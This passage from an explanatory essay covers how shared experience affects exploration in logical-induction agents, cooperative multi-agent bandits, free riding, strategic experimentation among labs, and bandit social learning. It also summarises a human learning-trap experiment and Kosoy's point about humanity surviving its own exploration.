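| For comparison, one agent makes all million decisions | 14 | 14 | About 83 |

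Sharing experience removes nearly all the exploration that separate learners would duplicate. It doesn't reduce total exploration below what one agent making every decision would need, because the theory's guarantee applies to the sequence of decisions, no matter how many agents make them.

### When one record can serve two kinds of problem

So far, all the agents have faced the same kind of problem. Now suppose some face red problems and others face blue ones. Both offer a choice between 5 and 10, but different programs determine the payoffs. A trader can bet against the 10 in blue problems only. When an agent explores in a red problem, none of that trader's contracts settle, so it loses nothing. If no proof links the two payoffs, the blue problems need infinitely many trials of their own, and so does any other kind of problem a trader can recognise.

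A single shared count can leave each kind waiting a very long time. If 100 kinds come up in rotation and agents explore at rate 1/n, each kind gets about 0.14 expected explorations in the first million problems. It takes about 10^217 problems to reach five. The separate counts in *Density Zero Exploration* avoid this. If each of the 100 kinds had its own count and explored at the full rate of 1/k on its kth problem, the first million problems would include about 980 explorations instead of 14. (The actual rule multiplies each rate by a weight, so it explores less at first and takes longer to correct the prices.)

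One record can serve both red and blue problems if a link between their payoffs has been proved. Suppose both payoff programs call the same subroutine, and the deductive process has proved that the 10 pays the same in the kth red problem as in the kth blue one. An agent explores by taking the 10 in the kth red problem and receives 1. Then "the agent takes the 10 in the kth blue problem and receives 0" is false. If the market gives every disproved sentence a price of zero, and "the agent takes the 10" still has a positive price, the trader can't keep the estimate for the blue problem low, even though nobody has taken the 10 there.

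The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that prices reflect each proof as soon as it appears, so that is an extra condition on the market. A resemblance between the two kinds of problem would not be enough on its own, because results in red problems don't favour traders who bet that the kinds are alike over traders who bet that they differ.

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) gives a version of this for bandits. In its example, the levers are restaurants, and diners weight features such as decor and noise differently. A diner's average enjoyment of a restaurant is the sum of its average feature scores, each multiplied by her weight for that feature.

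Suppose one diner cares only about decor and another only about noise. A third diner who cares equally about both can estimate how much she would enjoy each restaurant by averaging their enjoyment of it. If she cared instead about vegetarian food, their records wouldn't help her. Jung and colleagues prove that this method works when the weights a diner gives to such features are a small linear combination of other people's weights, and those people keep trying every restaurant often enough. She has to know their weights and their results. The formula linking the diners serves the same purpose as the proof linking red and blue problems.

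### Gamblers who pool their results

Bandit researchers have worked out how much exploration a group can avoid by sharing results when everyone faces the same levers. If two levers have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, a gambler who plays a million rounds alone must try the worse one about 680 times to meet Lai and Robbins' standard. A hundred such gamblers would try it about 68,000 times in total. If they share every result at once, they can do no better than one gambler with 100 million pulls, who needs about 900 trials, or about nine for each member of the group.

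When agents share experience, their total regret still grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (2022) draws this conclusion from an earlier lower bound. With M agents and T rounds, regret per agent can't grow more slowly than ln T or shrink faster than 1/M as M increases.

Agents can achieve low regret as a group while dividing it very unequally. In one family of methods, a leader does nearly all the exploring and tells the others what to do. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, point out that these methods achieve the best possible group regret, but the leader incurs almost all of it. This is a poor arrangement for a swarm of drones, where one drone that performs badly can crash into the rest. In the paper's own method, all the agents try the remaining levers in rotation and drop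 any lever that is clearly worse than another. They communicate only when an agent's recent results drift too far from the group's last shared average. With K levers, M agents and T rounds, even the worst-off agent's regret is of order (K/M) ln T, and the number of messages doesn't grow with T.

Delays limit what sharing can do. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, study agents that can talk only to their neighbours in a network, so news travels one link per round. With m agents and A levers, they show that each agent's regret is at most of order

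R/m + A² + A√(ln T),

where R is the regret of an agent on its own. As the group grows, the first term vanishes but the others remain. Earlier bounds for individual agents included a term that grew with the longest distance across the network. In a ring, adding agents would then shrink the first term but lengthen the journey for news. Barnea and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on that distance.

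### Waiting for someone else to explore

Designers build these groups to cooperate, but an agent that cares only about its own reward would prefer to let others explore. Jung and colleagues show that a free rider watching one competent learner can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs, whereas the regret of a learner on its own grows with ln T. The watched learner still has to try every lever as often as it would alone.

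In the simple setting, the free rider may not need to see the rewards. If the other agent's average regret tends to zero, that agent must eventually pull the best lever most of the time, so the free rider can identify the best lever by counting how often the other agent pulls each one.

If everyone can wait for others to explore, too little exploration may happen. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, analysed a game in which several players face the same two-armed bandit and learn from each other's trials. Information is then a public good, so players are tempted to free-ride. But Bolton and Harris also found an opposing incentive, now called the encouragement effect. A player may experiment more today because good news would lead others to experiment sooner, and she would learn from their results.

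Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give a simpler version in which sharing does nothing but divide the work. Each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and a bad one never pays. A good one pays nothing until a breakthrough, which arrives at a random time and settles the question. As long as no breakthrough comes, the players grow more pessimistic. A player on her own gives up when her probability that the option is good falls to

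p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs),

where s is the safe payoff, g is the average payoff of a good risky option, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces breakthroughs.

Suppose research labs are deciding whether to pursue a new type of drug. The safe payoff is 0.5 a year, and a good project is worth 1 a year. A good project takes ten years of work on average to produce a breakthrough, and the labs discount the future at 10% a year, so μ is 1 and p* is one third. A lab that starts out 60% confident that its project is good gives up after about 11 years without a breakthrough. It would therefore abandon a third of good projects before they succeeded.

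Cripps and colleagues show that if ten labs can watch each other's work, all use the same strategy and respond only to their shared level of confidence, they stop at the same p* as a single lab. Together they do the same 11 years of fruitless work, about 13 months each, and still miss a third of the good projects. If they maximised their joint payoff instead, μ + 1 in the formula would become μ + 10. They would continue until their confidence fell to one twelfth, which takes about 28 years of combined work, and would miss only 6% of the good projects.

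The encouragement effect disappears here because only a breakthrough could encourage other labs, and after a breakthrough there is nothing left to learn. The effect is also absent from *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), where players don't discount the future. In that model, a player's equilibrium level of experimentation never rises as more players join, and it falls wherever she splits her effort between the two options.

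Taking turns can help. Cripps and colleagues find that players acquire information faster when they share the burden of experimenting more equally. If no player is ever the last to experiment, they can acquire close to the ideal amount of information, though still too slowly.

### Agents who know everything and try nothing new

Free riders rely on others to explore. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if nobody explores on purpose. Customers arrive one at a time, see the full results of everyone before them, choose whichever of two products looks better, and leave forever. This is the sequence of one-decision agents described earlier, without the exploration rule.

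Suppose two products satisfy 60% and 50% of customers, and each starts with one review. There is a 20% chance that the better product's review is bad and the other's is good. The better product then has an average score of zero, while the worse one's average always stays above zero, so every later customer buys the worse one. Among a million customers, 100,000 fewer are satisfied than if everyone had bought the better product. Averaged over all cases, the loss is at least 20,000 satisfied customers, compared with about 68 under the best bandit rules.

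If two products are close in quality and start with N₀ reviews each, Banihashem and colleagues show that the chance that nobody ever buys the better one is at least of order 1/√N₀, so a hundred times as many reviews may cut the risk only tenfold. Pessimistic customers do no better. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers, so a complete shared record isn't a substitute for exploration.

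A few optimists can make a large difference. Suppose an optimist rates each product at its average score plus √(η/n), where n is the number of reviews and η measures how optimistic she is. If a fraction q of customers are optimists, and the rest stay within the same margin of the average, the total loss among T customers is at most of order

T·e^(−cη) + η/q,

for some positive constant c. If only one customer in a hundred is an optimist, the second term is 100 times larger than if all were, but it doesn't grow with T. The first term does, unless η grows with ln T. The optimists aren't trying to help anyone, but their purchases give everyone else the missing reviews.

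Differences between customers can have a similar effect. Banihashem and colleagues cite results showing that purely greedy choices work well if people's circumstances vary enough and a known linear formula links their rewards, which are strong assumptions. People then try different options for their own reasons, and others can learn from the results.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that the problem usually persists even when each customer makes several purchases and so has her own reason to experiment. In the paper's model, each agent makes the same fixed number of decisions, plans them optimally from the full history, and incurs a small penalty whenever she tries something. For any fixed number of decisions, there is still a positive chance that agents give up on the better option after a limited number of trials. The average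 loss again grows in proportion to the number of agents.

One exception is when each option always gives the same reward and each agent makes two decisions but cares only about the better result. The first agent tries both options, and all the other agents then know which is better.

The paper contrasts this with strategic experimentation, where it rules out such failures because each player lives forever and could eventually find the best option alone. This holds only if the players are patient enough. The drug labs also live forever, but they discount the future and abandon a third of the good projects.

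### Seeing what others choose, but not what they get

People often see what others do without learning how it turned out. Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, tested whether seeing only others' choices is enough to free someone from a learning trap, a false belief that persists because it stops the person from trying the options that would disprove it.

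Their 324 participants played beekeepers who decided whether to collect honey from various hives. Friendly bees gave 1 point, dangerous bees lost them 3, and avoiding a hive gave no points and no information. The bees varied in their body pattern, wings and number of legs. Two of these features mattered, and only one of their four combinations was dangerous. The best strategy was to avoid only that combination, which earned 12 points in a block of 16 hives. Many people instead avoided every bee that shared one particular feature with the dangerous ones. They were never stung but earned only 8 points, and they saw no evidence that they were missing any.

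In the first experiment, 56 of the 174 participants were in this trap after 64 hives. They then watched another player make 32 decisions, without seeing the results, and went back to playing. Nearly 40% of those who saw the best rule in use had adopted it by the end, while 93% of those who saw their own rule repeated stuck with it. People who had already found the best rule kept it, even if they watched someone use a worse one.

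The second experiment suggests this wasn't simple copying. Trapped participants watched a player whose rule was just as limited as their own but relied on the other feature. About 30% of them went on to find the best rule, which nobody had shown them. Seeing someone approach bees they avoided seems to have led them to try those bees themselves. On average, trapped participants who saw the different rule approached 58% of hives in the final phase, compared with 51% for those who saw their own rule.

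The groups were small, and the other player was a computer display that followed a fixed rule, although participants were told that its choices matched those of real people. Most trapped participants did not find the best rule even after seeing a different one. Watching others helped those who escaped see where to look, but they still had to explore for themselves. A logical inductor would get less from such a record because its contracts settle on payoffs. The wealthy trader would lose nothing from a list of other agents' choices without their results.

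### Parents, culture and the hot stove

Vanessa Kosoy has used shared experience to help explain why people don't seem to need dangerous experiments. Parents teach children that a hot stove will burn them, and adults can draw on much of civilisation's accumulated knowledge. This guides people to explore safely, much as the advisor does in Kosoy's theory of delegation.

Kosoy objected that this explanation only moves the problem from the individual to humanity as a whole. If we treat humanity as one agent, it still had to explore, because somebody had to touch the stove first. On this view, humanity survived its own exploration because the world happens to be fairly safe. For most of history, at least, it was hard for one person to do irreparable damage to everyone.

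Suppose one action is fatal, and the nth one-decision agent, from the second onwards, is forced to take it with probability 1/n. If the action kills only the agent that takes it, about 13 of the first million agents die on average, and the rest can learn from them. If it destroys everything the later agents depend on, the chance that none of the first million takes it is one in a million.

Kosoy made the same point about instincts, such as an inborn sense of three-dimensional space, which mean that people don't have to learn everything by trial. Evolution produced these instincts through its own trials, which was possible because it is hard to create a species that wipes out all life.
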